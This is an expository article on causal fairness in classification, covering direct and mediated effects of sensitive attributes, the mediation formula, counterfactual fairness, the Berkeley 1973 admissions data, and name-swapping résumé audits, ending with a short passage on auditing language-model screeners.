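# Direct and total causal effects in fair classification: blocking a sensitive attribute's direct influence while allowing influence through mediators

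## How a sensitive attribute's effect divides into direct and mediated parts

Fair classification is the part of machine learning concerned with models that sort people into categories, such as admitted or rejected, or high or low risk, when a sensitive attribute such as race or sex may influence the result. Many fairness criteria are statistical and compare rates between groups. Demographic parity, for instance, requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Causal criteria concern how the attribute influences the decision. It may do so directly, because the decision-maker treats otherwise identical applicants differently, or through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, such as a test score that reflects unequal schooling. Some causal criteria, of which counterfactual fairness is the best known, rule out all of the attribute's influence, while others rule out only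 its direct influence or its influence along a chosen set of causal paths.

The narrower prohibition, which covers only direct effects, has a counterpart in American employment law. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) takes its guideline from a 1996 appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". In such a dispute, the parties don't litigate the effect of sex on qualifications, or of qualifications on hiring. But it is hard to say what "everything else the same" means for a person whose qualifications might also have been different.

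### Causal graphs and the nested counterfactual

In a simple example, a university admits or rejects applicants from two groups. A is the sensitive attribute, 0 for the baseline group and 1 for the other. M is a test score, high or low, and Y is the decision, 1 for admission. In a causal graph, each variable is a node and each direct influence is an arrow. Here, the arrows A → M and M → Y carry the mediated effect, and A → Y carries the direct effect. Most real graphs also contain confounders, written C, which are common causes that make two variables correlate even if neither causes the other.

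Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If admissions officers also read an essay but the graph has no node for it, any influence of A that runs through the essay counts as direct.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The potential outcome Y(a) is the decision an applicant would receive if an intervention set A to a and the score were free to respond. M(a) is the score under the same intervention. Y(a, m) is the decision if an intervention set A to a and the score to m. The records contain at most one of Y(0) and Y(1) for each applicant.

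Separating the direct and mediated effects also requires the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)), which is the decision if A were a while the score took the value it would have had under a′. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the decision on an applicant whom the university treats as a member of group 1 but who has the score they would have earned in group 0. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) interpret the court's test this way, with "different race" fixing the first argument and "everything else the same" fixing the second. No real applicant is in this mixed situation, though something like it can be arranged for some causes. Their example is a nicotine patch, which gives a person as much nicotine as a smoker gets but only as much smoke exposure as a non-smoker has.

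### The effects in one example

Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 score high. The university admits 80% of group 0 applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores. For group 1, the rates are 70% and 20%. Suppose for now that there are no confounders, so these observed rates are the ones an intervention would produce.

The total effect (TE) is the change in the average outcome when A changes and everything downstream responds, E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0)). Group 0's average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 and group 1's is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the total effect is −0.20.

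The controlled direct effect (CDE), E(Y(1, m)) − E(Y(0, m)), is the change in the expected outcome when the sensitive attribute changes from 0 to 1 and the score is held at the same value m for everybody. It is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.10 at high scores and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.10 at low scores.

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of changing A while each person keeps the score they would have had under the baseline: E(Y(1, M(0))) − E(Y(0)). Applying group 1's admission rates to group 0's scores gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, so the NDE is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the part of the total effect that comes through the change in the score: E(Y(1)) − E(Y(1, M(0))) = 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The two add up to the total effect because E(Y(1, M(0))) cancels.

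Ten points of the twenty-point gap therefore come from treating people with equal scores differently, and the other ten come from differences in scores. The university must close only the first ten points under a rule against direct effects, but all twenty under a rule against total effects.

Pearl illustrated both natural effects with sex and hiring. With men as the baseline, the direct effect is the expected change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the disparity expected to remain if employers could no longer learn an applicant's sex. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the score at a fixed value never removes the arrow from A to Y.

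Some of the literature calls the raw gap between groups in observed data, E(Y | A=1) − E(Y | A=0), total variation. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits it into the total effect of A and a spurious association that comes from confounders rather than from A. Nabi and Shpitser constructed a case where the spurious association hides the total effect. The attribute is a past conviction, which some American states forbid employers to hold against applicants, and the confounder is gender. Half the cohort are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without, compared with 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without. The raw hiring rates are 5.95% for people with convictions and 5.15% for people without, which suggests no penalty. Averaging each rate over an equal mix of men and women gives 3.5% and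 12.5%. The total effect of a conviction is therefore −9 points, but a spurious association of +9.8 points offsets it in the raw rates.

### When the attribute and the score interact

In the first version of the university example, being in group 1 lowers an applicant's chance of admission by ten percentage points at every score. If only group 1's admission rates change, to 0.8 at high scores and 0.1 at low scores, the university admits high scorers from both groups at the same rate and penalises group 1 only among low scorers. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is then 0 at high scores and −0.20 at low scores.

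A single figure for the direct effect then has to average over scores, and it depends on which group's scores are used. Pearl showed that in a simple graph like this one, the NDE is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the baseline group's mediator distribution. With group 0's scores it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.08. With group 1's scores it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.12. The university treats applicants the same way in both calculations, but the results differ because the penalty applies only to low scores, which are more common in group 1.

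| Quantity | Contrast of averages | Group 1 rates 0.7 and 0.2 | Group 1 rates 0.8 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1) − Y(0) | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| CDE at high scores | Y(1, high) − Y(0, high) | −0.10 | 0 |
| CDE at low scores | Y(1, low) − Y(0, low) | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| NDE with group 0's scores | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| NIE that completes it | Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | −0.10 | −0.14 |
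| NDE with group 1's scores | Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| NIE that completes it | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Either pairing recovers the total effect of −0.22. Epidemiologists call the direct effect "pure" when it uses scores under A=0 and "total" when it uses scores under A=1, the terms in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. If both parts are taken from the group 0 baseline, −0.08 and −0.10 sum to −0.18, which is 0.04 smaller in size than the total effect. The difference is the interaction between group and score. A high score raises a group 1 applicant's chances by 0.7 but a group 0 applicant's by only 0.5, and the share of high scorers is 20 percentage points lower in group 1, so the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Pearl's definition of the indirect effect keeps A at the baseline. His theorem therefore sets the total effect equal to the direct effect minus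 the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0. The plain sum holds only in special cases such as linear models, so comparing published figures requires checking which indirect effect they report.

Interaction can account for the entire total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects measured from the untreated baseline are both zero, even though the drug works.

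The choice of baseline can change the outcome of a fairness rule. A regulator who tolerates a direct effect of up to ten points would pass the second university if the effect were averaged over group 0's scores, but fail it if group 1's scores were used. Direct effects of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. If group 1's admission rates were 0.9 for high scorers and 0.15 for low scorers, the NDE with group 0's scores would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (−0.15) = 0, although the university would be admitting low scorers from group 1 half as often as low scorers from group 0.

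### The mediation formula and its assumptions

The problem of separating the two effects came out of epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that the usual method of adjusting for the intermediate variable can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. They also showed that a trial which randomises only the exposure cannot separate the effects without special assumptions, even if every subject receives both exposures in turn, because it reveals Y(0) and Y(1) but not Y(1, M(0)). The paper introduced the "pure direct effect", which Pearl later called the natural direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) note in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*.

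Pearl's contribution in 2001 was a set of conditions under which ordinary data suffice, with expressions for computing the effects. He later gave the result its name in *The Mediation Formula* (2011). With confounders C, in the form whose parts add up to the total effect, it reads:

NDE = Σ (E(Y | A=1, m, c) − E(Y | A=0, m, c)) × P(m | A=0, c) × P(c)

NIE = Σ E(Y | A=1, m, c) × (P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)) × P(c)

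Both sums run over all values m of the mediator and c of the confounders. To get the direct effect, one compares the groups' outcomes at each score among people with the same C, weights each difference by how common that score is in group 0, and averages over C. One can estimate every term on the right from records. With no confounders, the formula reduces to the arithmetic of the university example.

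The formula yields a number from any dataset, but whether that number is the natural direct effect depends on assumptions. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) groups these into consistency, conditional independence and positivity.

Consistency means that the recorded decision for an applicant with A=a and M=m is the one that setting A to a and M to m would have produced. It fails when one person's attribute affects another person's outcome. It is doubtful even for a university with a fixed number of places, because each admission takes a place from another applicant.

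Positivity, or overlap, is the only one of the three conditions that can be checked with data. Every stratum of C must contain members of both groups, and for the NDE with group 0's scores, every score that occurs in group 0 must also occur in group 1 in the same stratum. If a stratum has no high scorers from group 1, the data don't show how the university treats such applicants. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the condition is asymmetric, so data may support estimating one of the two natural direct effects but not the other.

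Conditional independence is the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding between A and Y, A and M, or M and Y. Assigning A by coin toss would prevent confounding in the first two relationships but not the third. For example, an applicant's diligence may both raise the test score and produce a better essay.

A further requirement, which is hard to meet in fairness work, is that no common cause of M and Y can be an effect of A. Suppose that A influences which school an applicant attends, and that the school both raises the score and impresses the committee. Leaving the school out confounds the relationship between score and decision, while adjusting for it as part of C removes some of A's effect. The natural direct effect is then not identifiable, which means that no amount of data on these variables would determine it. A controlled direct effect can still be estimable if the school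 is recorded. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest computing bounds, running a sensitivity analysis, or treating school and score together as mediators and studying the effects along separate paths. They relay a warning that such common causes are likely unless the mediator follows soon after the exposure. The gap here is long, because sex and race are present from birth and a university entrance test comes about seventeen years later.

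This requirement is one half of what statisticians call cross-world independence. Given C, the score an applicant would have had in group 0 must be independent of the decision they would have received in group 1 at any given score. These two quantities cannot occur in the same world. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the model used to justify the formula correctly predicts every possible experiment on A, M and Y but still gets the natural direct effect wrong. Critics who follow Popper conclude that the independence claim is unscientific, and Naimi et al. (2014) summarise the long-running dispute for epidemiologists. Robins and Richardson offer a partial reconciliation. If A can be split into components that act separately, the natural direct effect becomes the result of an experiment on those components. In the university example, the components might be the name on the application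 and the upbringing that influenced the score. This split is plausible for a name on a form but much less so for an interview, where the committee is exposed to upbringing and appearance together.

The estimated direct effect can depend heavily on the assumed causal graph. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) uses two different graphs to decompose the gap between women and men in the probability of a low income in the Adult census data. With education as the confounder and weekly working hours as the mediator, the raw gap was about 19 points and the direct effect about 16. With household relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the raw gap was about 17 points and the direct effect about −0.5. Nearly the whole gap in the second decomposition was spurious, almost all of it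 through the relationship variable. Neither graph is easy to defend. Gender can affect how much schooling a person gets, which would make education a mediator. The relationship categories in the original Adult data include "husband" and "wife", each of which contains almost exclusively one sex.

### Effects on the outcome and effects on the prediction

The definitions above use Y, the recorded outcome, but they also apply to Ŷ, the prediction of a classifier trained on those records. The effects on Y and Ŷ can differ, because a direct effect on Y reflects the people and institutions that generated the data, while a direct effect on Ŷ reflects the model. If Y is past admission, a direct effect points to how officers treated applicants. If Y is graduation, it points to something that happened after they enrolled. Constraining the model doesn't change the direct effect on Y, and the sensitive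 attribute can directly affect Ŷ even when it has no direct effect on Y.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Mind the Gap* that, if the graph has no hidden confounding, the direct, indirect and spurious effects of A are the same for Y as for the best probability score, meaning the one that minimises squared error given A, C and M. But most decisions are yes or no, and the cut-off that turns a score into a decision can change every effect. In their example, a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. The best score is 0.49 for each woman and 0.51 for each man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would hire every man and no woman. Two points of that 100-point gap come from the old outcomes and 98 from the cut-off.

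The first version of the university gives equally odd results. The best trained scores there are the admission rates for high and low scorers on the test, which are 0.8 and 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 and 0.2 in group 1. A cut-off at 0.5 admits all high scorers and no low scorers from either group. The total effect on Ŷ is −0.20, the same as on Y, but now all of it runs through the test score and the direct effect is zero. Raising the cut-off to 0.75, with the same trained scores, admits only high scorers from group 0. The total effect becomes −0.60, and all of it is direct when group 0's test scores are the baseline.

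Plecko and Bareinboim ask which of two regulatory standards applies when the law accepts a mediated path because the business needs the mediator. Under what they call weak business necessity, the score may carry as much of A's effect along that path as Y does, but the cut-off must not add to the difference. Under strong necessity, the cut-off may amplify it. An employer can know that using a test score is lawful without knowing which standard applies.

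They also found the gap between Y and a prediction in real data on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending used by courts in Broward County, Florida. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending within two years, but it did have a significant direct effect on the score. The mediators in their graph were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, so anything else that differed by race and entered the score would count as part of the direct effect. The finding therefore does not establish that the score used race itself.

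## Berkeley graduate admissions: department choice as a mediator

The University of California, Berkeley decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study for autumn 1973. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Each applicant applied to a particular department, whose faculty largely decided whether to admit them. The causal graph is therefore the one from the university example, with department choice in place of the test score. A is sex (0 for men, 1 for women), M is the department and Y is admission.

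### The 1973 figures

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), calculated that Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women if it had admitted men and women at the same rate, then looked for the departments responsible. They distinguished bias, an association between sex and admission that is unlikely to be due to chance, from discrimination, a decision influenced by sex when sex is irrelevant to the applicant's qualifications. Of the 85 departments that allowed a comparison, four showed significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six showed significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

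The missing women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and their share was generally higher in departments that were harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues compared this to a school of equally sized fish swimming at a net with two sizes of mesh. If the females all try the small mesh and the males all try the large one, only males get through, even though a fish's sex doesn't affect whether it fits through either mesh.

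To allow for this, they calculated how many women each department would have admitted at its overall rate for both sexes, and added up the results. The total was 1,433, and the departments admitted 1,493. For 1969 to 1972, the number of women admitted ranged from 4 below the calculated total to 25 above it, differences small enough to be chance. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women.

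Most later work uses a smaller dataset of only the six largest departments, which comes with the statistical language R. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, these departments admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%), a wider gap than on the whole campus. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the breakdown by department, but it has one misprint. It lists 835 men in department A, which should be 825 to match the total.

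| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's, in points | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | +20 | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | +5 | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | −3 | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | +2 | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | −4 | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | +1 | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.4% | −14.1 | 2,691 | 1,835 |

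More than half the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants. Within departments, men's and women's admission rates were close, except in department A, where the women's rate was 20 points higher. That difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If there are no confounders, the mediation formula can be used to calculate a direct effect from the table, but the result depends heavily on whose department choices are used as weights. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, quote Pearl's thought experiment in which the women keep their department preferences and change only the sex on the application form. At the men's admission rates for each department, 30.3% of the women would have been admitted, compared with the actual 30.4%, so the direct effect is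 practically zero. If the men keep their departments but are admitted at the women's rates, the share of men admitted rises from 44.5% to about 52%, a direct effect of 7 points in favour of women. Weighting departments by all their applicants, as in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

The three figures differ mainly because of department A, which received 31% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's. The zero is partly the result of women doing slightly worse than men in C and E, where over half of them applied, and much better in A, where few did. None of the figures shows a direct effect against women overall, but they don't rule out an effect of sex in individual departments.

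### Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness

Demographic parity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). A classifier that reproduced the six departments' decisions would have a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates, so it would violate parity regardless of what caused the gap. To close the gap without changing men's rates or anyone's choice of department, the university would have to raise women's rates by 14 points on average. Women are currently admitted at about the same rate as men in the departments they choose, so this would create a direct effect of about 14 points in their favour.

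Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply a similar idea to individuals. Let X stand for everything recorded about a person other than A. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a, every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides concern the same person, with the same recorded history, and only the intervention on the sensitive attribute A differs. To work out the right-hand side for a woman who applied to department F, one first infers her likely background variables, the unrecorded causes of her choices and results, then sets her sex to male and recomputes everything downstream, including the department. With the same background, she might have applied to department A as a man. If the classifier gives applicants to department A a better chance, it is counterfactually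 unfair to her, even if it never uses sex and treats everyone within a department identically. Comparing her with an actual man who applied to F would test only the direct effect.

Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity, and Bhadane and colleagues prove that it implies parity in the Berkeley graph. Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. A university that admitted the strongest 40% of men and the weakest 40% of women would satisfy parity, even though changing the applicant's sex would reverse four decisions in five. The criteria are still close enough that one paper is titled "Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity", to which another replies with *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

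The usual way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that A does not affect, because changing A then leaves every input unchanged. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, requires the analyst to supply a causal model. For each training record, it samples the background variables from their distribution given that record. It then fits a predictor to these samples and any recorded variables that A does not affect. For a new applicant, it samples the background variables again and averages the predictions.

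The amount of usable information depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Under the weakest assumptions, the analyst can use only recorded variables that A does not affect, and there are often very few. Stronger assumptions include a hidden trait and a probability model of how that trait and A together produce the recorded variables. Under the strongest, the analyst models each recorded variable as a part explained by A plus an error term, and predicts from the error terms.

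Kusner and colleagues tried the two stronger versions on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-test scores, with race and sex as sensitive attributes. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model that used all the variables, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, 0.929 for predictions from a hidden trait they called knowledge, and 0.918 for predictions from error terms. The last two were modestly less accurate, but their fairness depends on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of structural equations fit the same data, even when the data come from experiments.

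The Berkeley records contain only sex, department and decision. Sex affects department choice, so the weakest version of the algorithm would have no inputs and would give all 4,526 applicants the same 39% chance of admission. The stronger versions would need an assumption about what else influences department choice, such as a preference for crowded fields that is equally common in men and women, but the three recorded variables could not confirm that assumption.

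Kusner and colleagues judge the higher rejection rate of women acceptable if applicants control their choice of department. For such cases, they offer a path-dependent variant instead of their main definition. The variant changes the sensitive attribute A along the unfair paths while the other variables keep their actual values, so a woman who applied to department F stays in department F. Bhadane and colleagues show that, without hidden confounding, testing this variant on the Berkeley data amounts to testing whether admission is independent of sex within each department.

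### Declaring a mediator acceptable

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) makes the judgement about department choice an explicit part of its definition of discrimination. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable, and only the direct arrow from sex to admission must be removed. If there are no resolving variables, every causal path from A to the prediction is forbidden, which gives a causal version of demographic parity.

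Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. From the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, a variable affected by A that we decide should not influence the prediction. Names, visual features and languages spoken at home are examples. A predictor avoids proxy discrimination if Ŷ has the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the proxy. Intervening on a proxy is easier to imagine than intervening on sex or race, since an employer can change the name on an application form.

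Leaving a variable out of a model does not always block the path through it. Suppose the proxy is the language spoken at home, coded as a number P, and the model also uses a verbal test score X to which the home language contributes βP. Dropping P leaves that contribution in X. In a linear model, predicting from X − βP removes it, but this requires P as an input.

The same problem arises with a resolving variable. Let M be a number that describes the department, such as its rejection rate, and let X be a rating of the applicant's references, with X = αA + βM + noise. If a linear predictor gives X a weight of λ, A has an unresolved effect of λα on the prediction. Giving A a weight of −λα cancels this effect and keeps the rest of X. A predictor that can't use A can remove the effect only by setting λ to zero, which also discards the acceptable influence of department on the references. A rule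 that forbids using sex as an input can therefore force a predictor to discard more information to meet a direct-effect criterion.

Data alone cannot establish which causal paths exist. Kilbertus and colleagues showed this with two causal graphs, taken from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro, that can generate identical records and have the same best predictor. In one graph, A affects the prediction only through the resolving variable, while in the other it also does so through paths that bypass that variable. No criterion computed from the records, including demographic parity, can distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to supply the graph. Whether a variable counts as resolving is a further moral or legal judgement.

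### An experiment with an added direct effect

The original Berkeley data make a poor test for software that removes direct effects against women, since they contain hardly any. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore altered the six-department dataset so that the decisions favoured men and discriminated against women. (They describe the original decisions as depending on sex entirely through department choice, which overlooks department A, and they give the men's original admission rate as 45.5% where the counts yield 44.5%.)

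On the altered data, a predictor that used both sex and department matched 71.6% of the decisions. A predictor that used only the effect of department matched 67.9%, the target for a method that removes only the direct effect. Chiappa and Gillam's method, which corrects the variables affected by unfair paths and then predicts from the corrected values, matched 67.1%. They trained it on 3,500 applicants and tested it on the other 1,026.

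The 3.7-point drop in accuracy between the first two predictors comes from no longer imitating the added discrimination. It is a loss only if the altered decisions are correct, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The remaining 0.8 points, about eight people in the test set, were lost because the researchers passed department choice through a hidden variable and back. Department choice needed no correction in this experiment, but they wanted to see how much information the procedure would lose.

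Accuracy is only indirect evidence that the method removed the direct effect. A predictor could also reach 67.1% accuracy by using some of the forbidden information and making other mistakes. Comparing the method's predictions for men and women in the same department would have been a better check, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for Berkeley.

### Hidden common causes

The analysis so far assumes that department choice and admission have no unrecorded common cause. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel, printed in a 1977 volume edited by Fairley and Mosteller. According to Bhadane and colleagues, his example of such a cause was the applicant's state of residence.

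An invented example shows how applicants' state of residence could hide discrimination against women. One department favours Californians and another favours applicants from elsewhere. Each admits 60% of men from its favoured group and 20% of other men, but only 50% and 10% of the corresponding women. The favoured group makes up half of each department's male applicants but three quarters of its female applicants, because women more often choose the department that favours them. Each department therefore admits 40% of its men (half of 60% plus half of 20%) and 40% of its women (three quarters of 50% plus a quarter of 10%). The overall rates are equal even though every woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than that of a man from the same group applying to the same department.

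The same mechanism can make an effect appear where there is none. If these departments treated women exactly like men, they would admit 50% of the women and 40% of the men, and an investigator without data on residence would conclude that they favoured women.

Pearl addressed this by using the controlled direct effect instead of comparing people who happened to choose the same department. When the common cause, residence, is recorded, the analyst can estimate this effect by comparing men and women with the same residence in the same department. Berkeley's published data don't include residence or, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, any measure of qualifications. Bickel and colleagues assumed that male and female applicants to a given field were equally qualified, and they conceded that this assumption was false in its broadest sense.

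Bhadane and colleagues asked what the data can still establish if department choice and admission may share any hidden cause whatever. They kept the assumption that nothing confounds sex itself. The controlled direct effect in department m then lies between

P(Y=1, M=m | A=1) + P(Y=0, M=m | A=0) − 1

and

1 − P(Y=0, M=m | A=1) − P(Y=1, M=m | A=0).

The interval is wide when few people apply to the department, because the data don't show how it would have treated everyone else. For department A, the women it admitted are 4.8% of all women in the dataset and the men it rejected are 11.6% of all men, so the lower limit is −0.84. The upper limit is +0.80, so the data are compatible with almost any degree of discrimination in either direction.

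Bhadane and colleagues tested whether zero lies inside all six intervals. It did in all of the million draws from their statistical model, and they concluded that the fairness of the Berkeley decisions is "undecidable" from these data. With this pattern of applications, no set of decisions could have failed the test, because zero can fall outside a department's interval only if the department's share of all women's applications and its share of all men's add up to more than 100%. The largest such sum is 44%, in department C. The test would have more power if most people applied to the same department.

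This result allows for hidden causes of any strength. To overturn the finding of no direct discrimination, rather than just leave the question open, a critic needs a hidden cause strong enough to conceal a penalty against women. In the invented case, favoured residence raises the chance of admission by 40 points and is 25 points more common among women, so it adds ten points (0.40 × 0.25) to their admission rate, which hides the penalty. In Berkeley's department A, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. A trait that raised the chance of admission by 40 points would have to be over 50 points more common among the department's female applicants before that advantage concealed any penalty.

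Such a trait could exist. Bhadane and colleagues suggest department-specific technical skills, which may affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Only 12% of department A's applicants were women, and women who apply to such a department may be unusually well prepared. But this kind of selection would have to work in a similar direction across many departments to reverse the campus-wide finding.

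### Department choice and capacity

Another objection is that department choice may not qualify as a resolving variable, even if the direct effect is calculated correctly. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. They attributed part of this to mathematics, because many fields required a long sequence of mathematics courses that fewer women had taken, and the fields that required less mathematics tended to be harder to enter. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) concludes that the outcome can be unfair even if the committees were fair, because of what causes men and women to choose differently.

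Kusner and colleagues reply that an applicant's free choice overrides the cultural background behind it. That is hard to accept for someone who never had the mathematics courses that engineering requires. Bickel and colleagues gave the more practical answer that one must locate prejudicial treatment accurately before trying to reduce it. If the cause lies in schools, so does the remedy, and they suggested that the university use its influence to equalise the preparation of girls and boys. They also warned that federal agencies relying on the campus totals would have felt justified in withholding research money, which supported female as well as male graduate students.

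This answer works for the arrow from sex to department, which an admissions committee can do little to control. But the mediated effect also depends on the arrow from department to admission, which the university influences through the number of places it funds. Bickel and colleagues attributed the crowding partly to students in the humanities and social sciences taking longer to finish, which left less room for new students, and partly to weaker demand from employers. Both factors made admission harder in the fields where women applied, though neither was a decision about women.

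If each of the six departments had admitted 39% of its male applicants and 39% of its female applicants, the gap would have disappeared with no change in where people applied. Department F would have had to admit about 280 people instead of 46, and department A about 360 instead of 600. A university might have good reasons not to do this, such as the cost of teaching or the lack of jobs for graduates. A rule against direct effects would not require it to give those reasons, because the rule only requires each department to treat its male and female applicants alike, however many places it has.

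## Résumé screening: measuring the direct effect by changing only the name

A hidden common cause could have affected the Berkeley results because applicants chose their own departments. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. They write a résumé, put a name that suggests one race or sex on some copies and a name that suggests another on the rest, and compare the responses. Because they assign the names at random, any difference in average quality between the two groups of applications is due to chance.

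Let A be the race that the name suggests (0 for white, 1 for Black), M the rest of the résumé, and Y = 1 if the employer responds with an invitation. The difference in invitation rates between the two versions of a résumé m estimates E(Y(1, m)) − E(Y(0, m)), the controlled direct effect at m. Estimating it requires no cross-world assumption, unlike estimating the natural direct effect. The main result of such an experiment, often called an audit, is an average of this effect over the résumés the researchers wrote, and the qualifications on those résumés may differ considerably from those of real applicants.

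### Employers in Boston and Chicago

Researchers in Britain had used matched written applications since about 1970, but most later audits follow the design of Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They picked first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as distinctively Black, although they were in the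 birth records.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight additional years of experience.

The gap was 2.3 points among the weaker résumés (8.5% against 6.2%) and 4.1 points among the stronger ones (10.8% against 6.7%). Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that better credentials help Black applicants less. If so, A and M interact, and the direct effect depends on which résumés are used. But the difference between the two gaps is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, while the evidence for the overall gap is much stronger.

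A callback is also only the first stage of hiring. The experiment could not measure job offers or wages, and it did not cover jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

### Names and social class

A name may suggest a poor family as well as a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records showing what share of mothers of children with each name had finished high school. The share was 92% for the white women's names in the experiment and 61% for the Black women's names. Among all girls born in the state in those years, it was 84% for white girls and 70% for Black girls. The chosen women's names therefore exaggerated the racial gap in mothers' education, which was 31 points for those names and 14 points among all girls. For the men's names, the gap was 25 points, compared with 15 among all boys.

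Within each race, employers did not prefer names from better-educated families, as would be expected if class explained the gap. About 70% of the mothers of girls named Kenya had finished high school, compared with 31% for Latonya, yet the callback rate was 8.7% for Kenya and 9.1% for Latonya. The correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, though never statistically significant.

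This is useful evidence against the class explanation, but each correlation rests on only eight or nine names, with about 200 résumés per woman's name and 70 per man's. The correlations also can't detect employers who assume that all Black applicants are poor, whatever their first names. The experiment's randomly assigned home addresses provided a separate check for that. Applicants from richer neighbourhoods got more callbacks, but a good address helped Black applicants no more than white ones. If the names had mainly signalled poverty, we would expect a good address to narrow the callback gap.

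### Audits of language models

Some employers now screen applications with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can run the same experiment on these models at a much larger scale. They can also submit both versions of a résumé in separate sessions and observe both Y(0, m) and Y(1, m) for the same application, which is rarely possible with a human recruiter.

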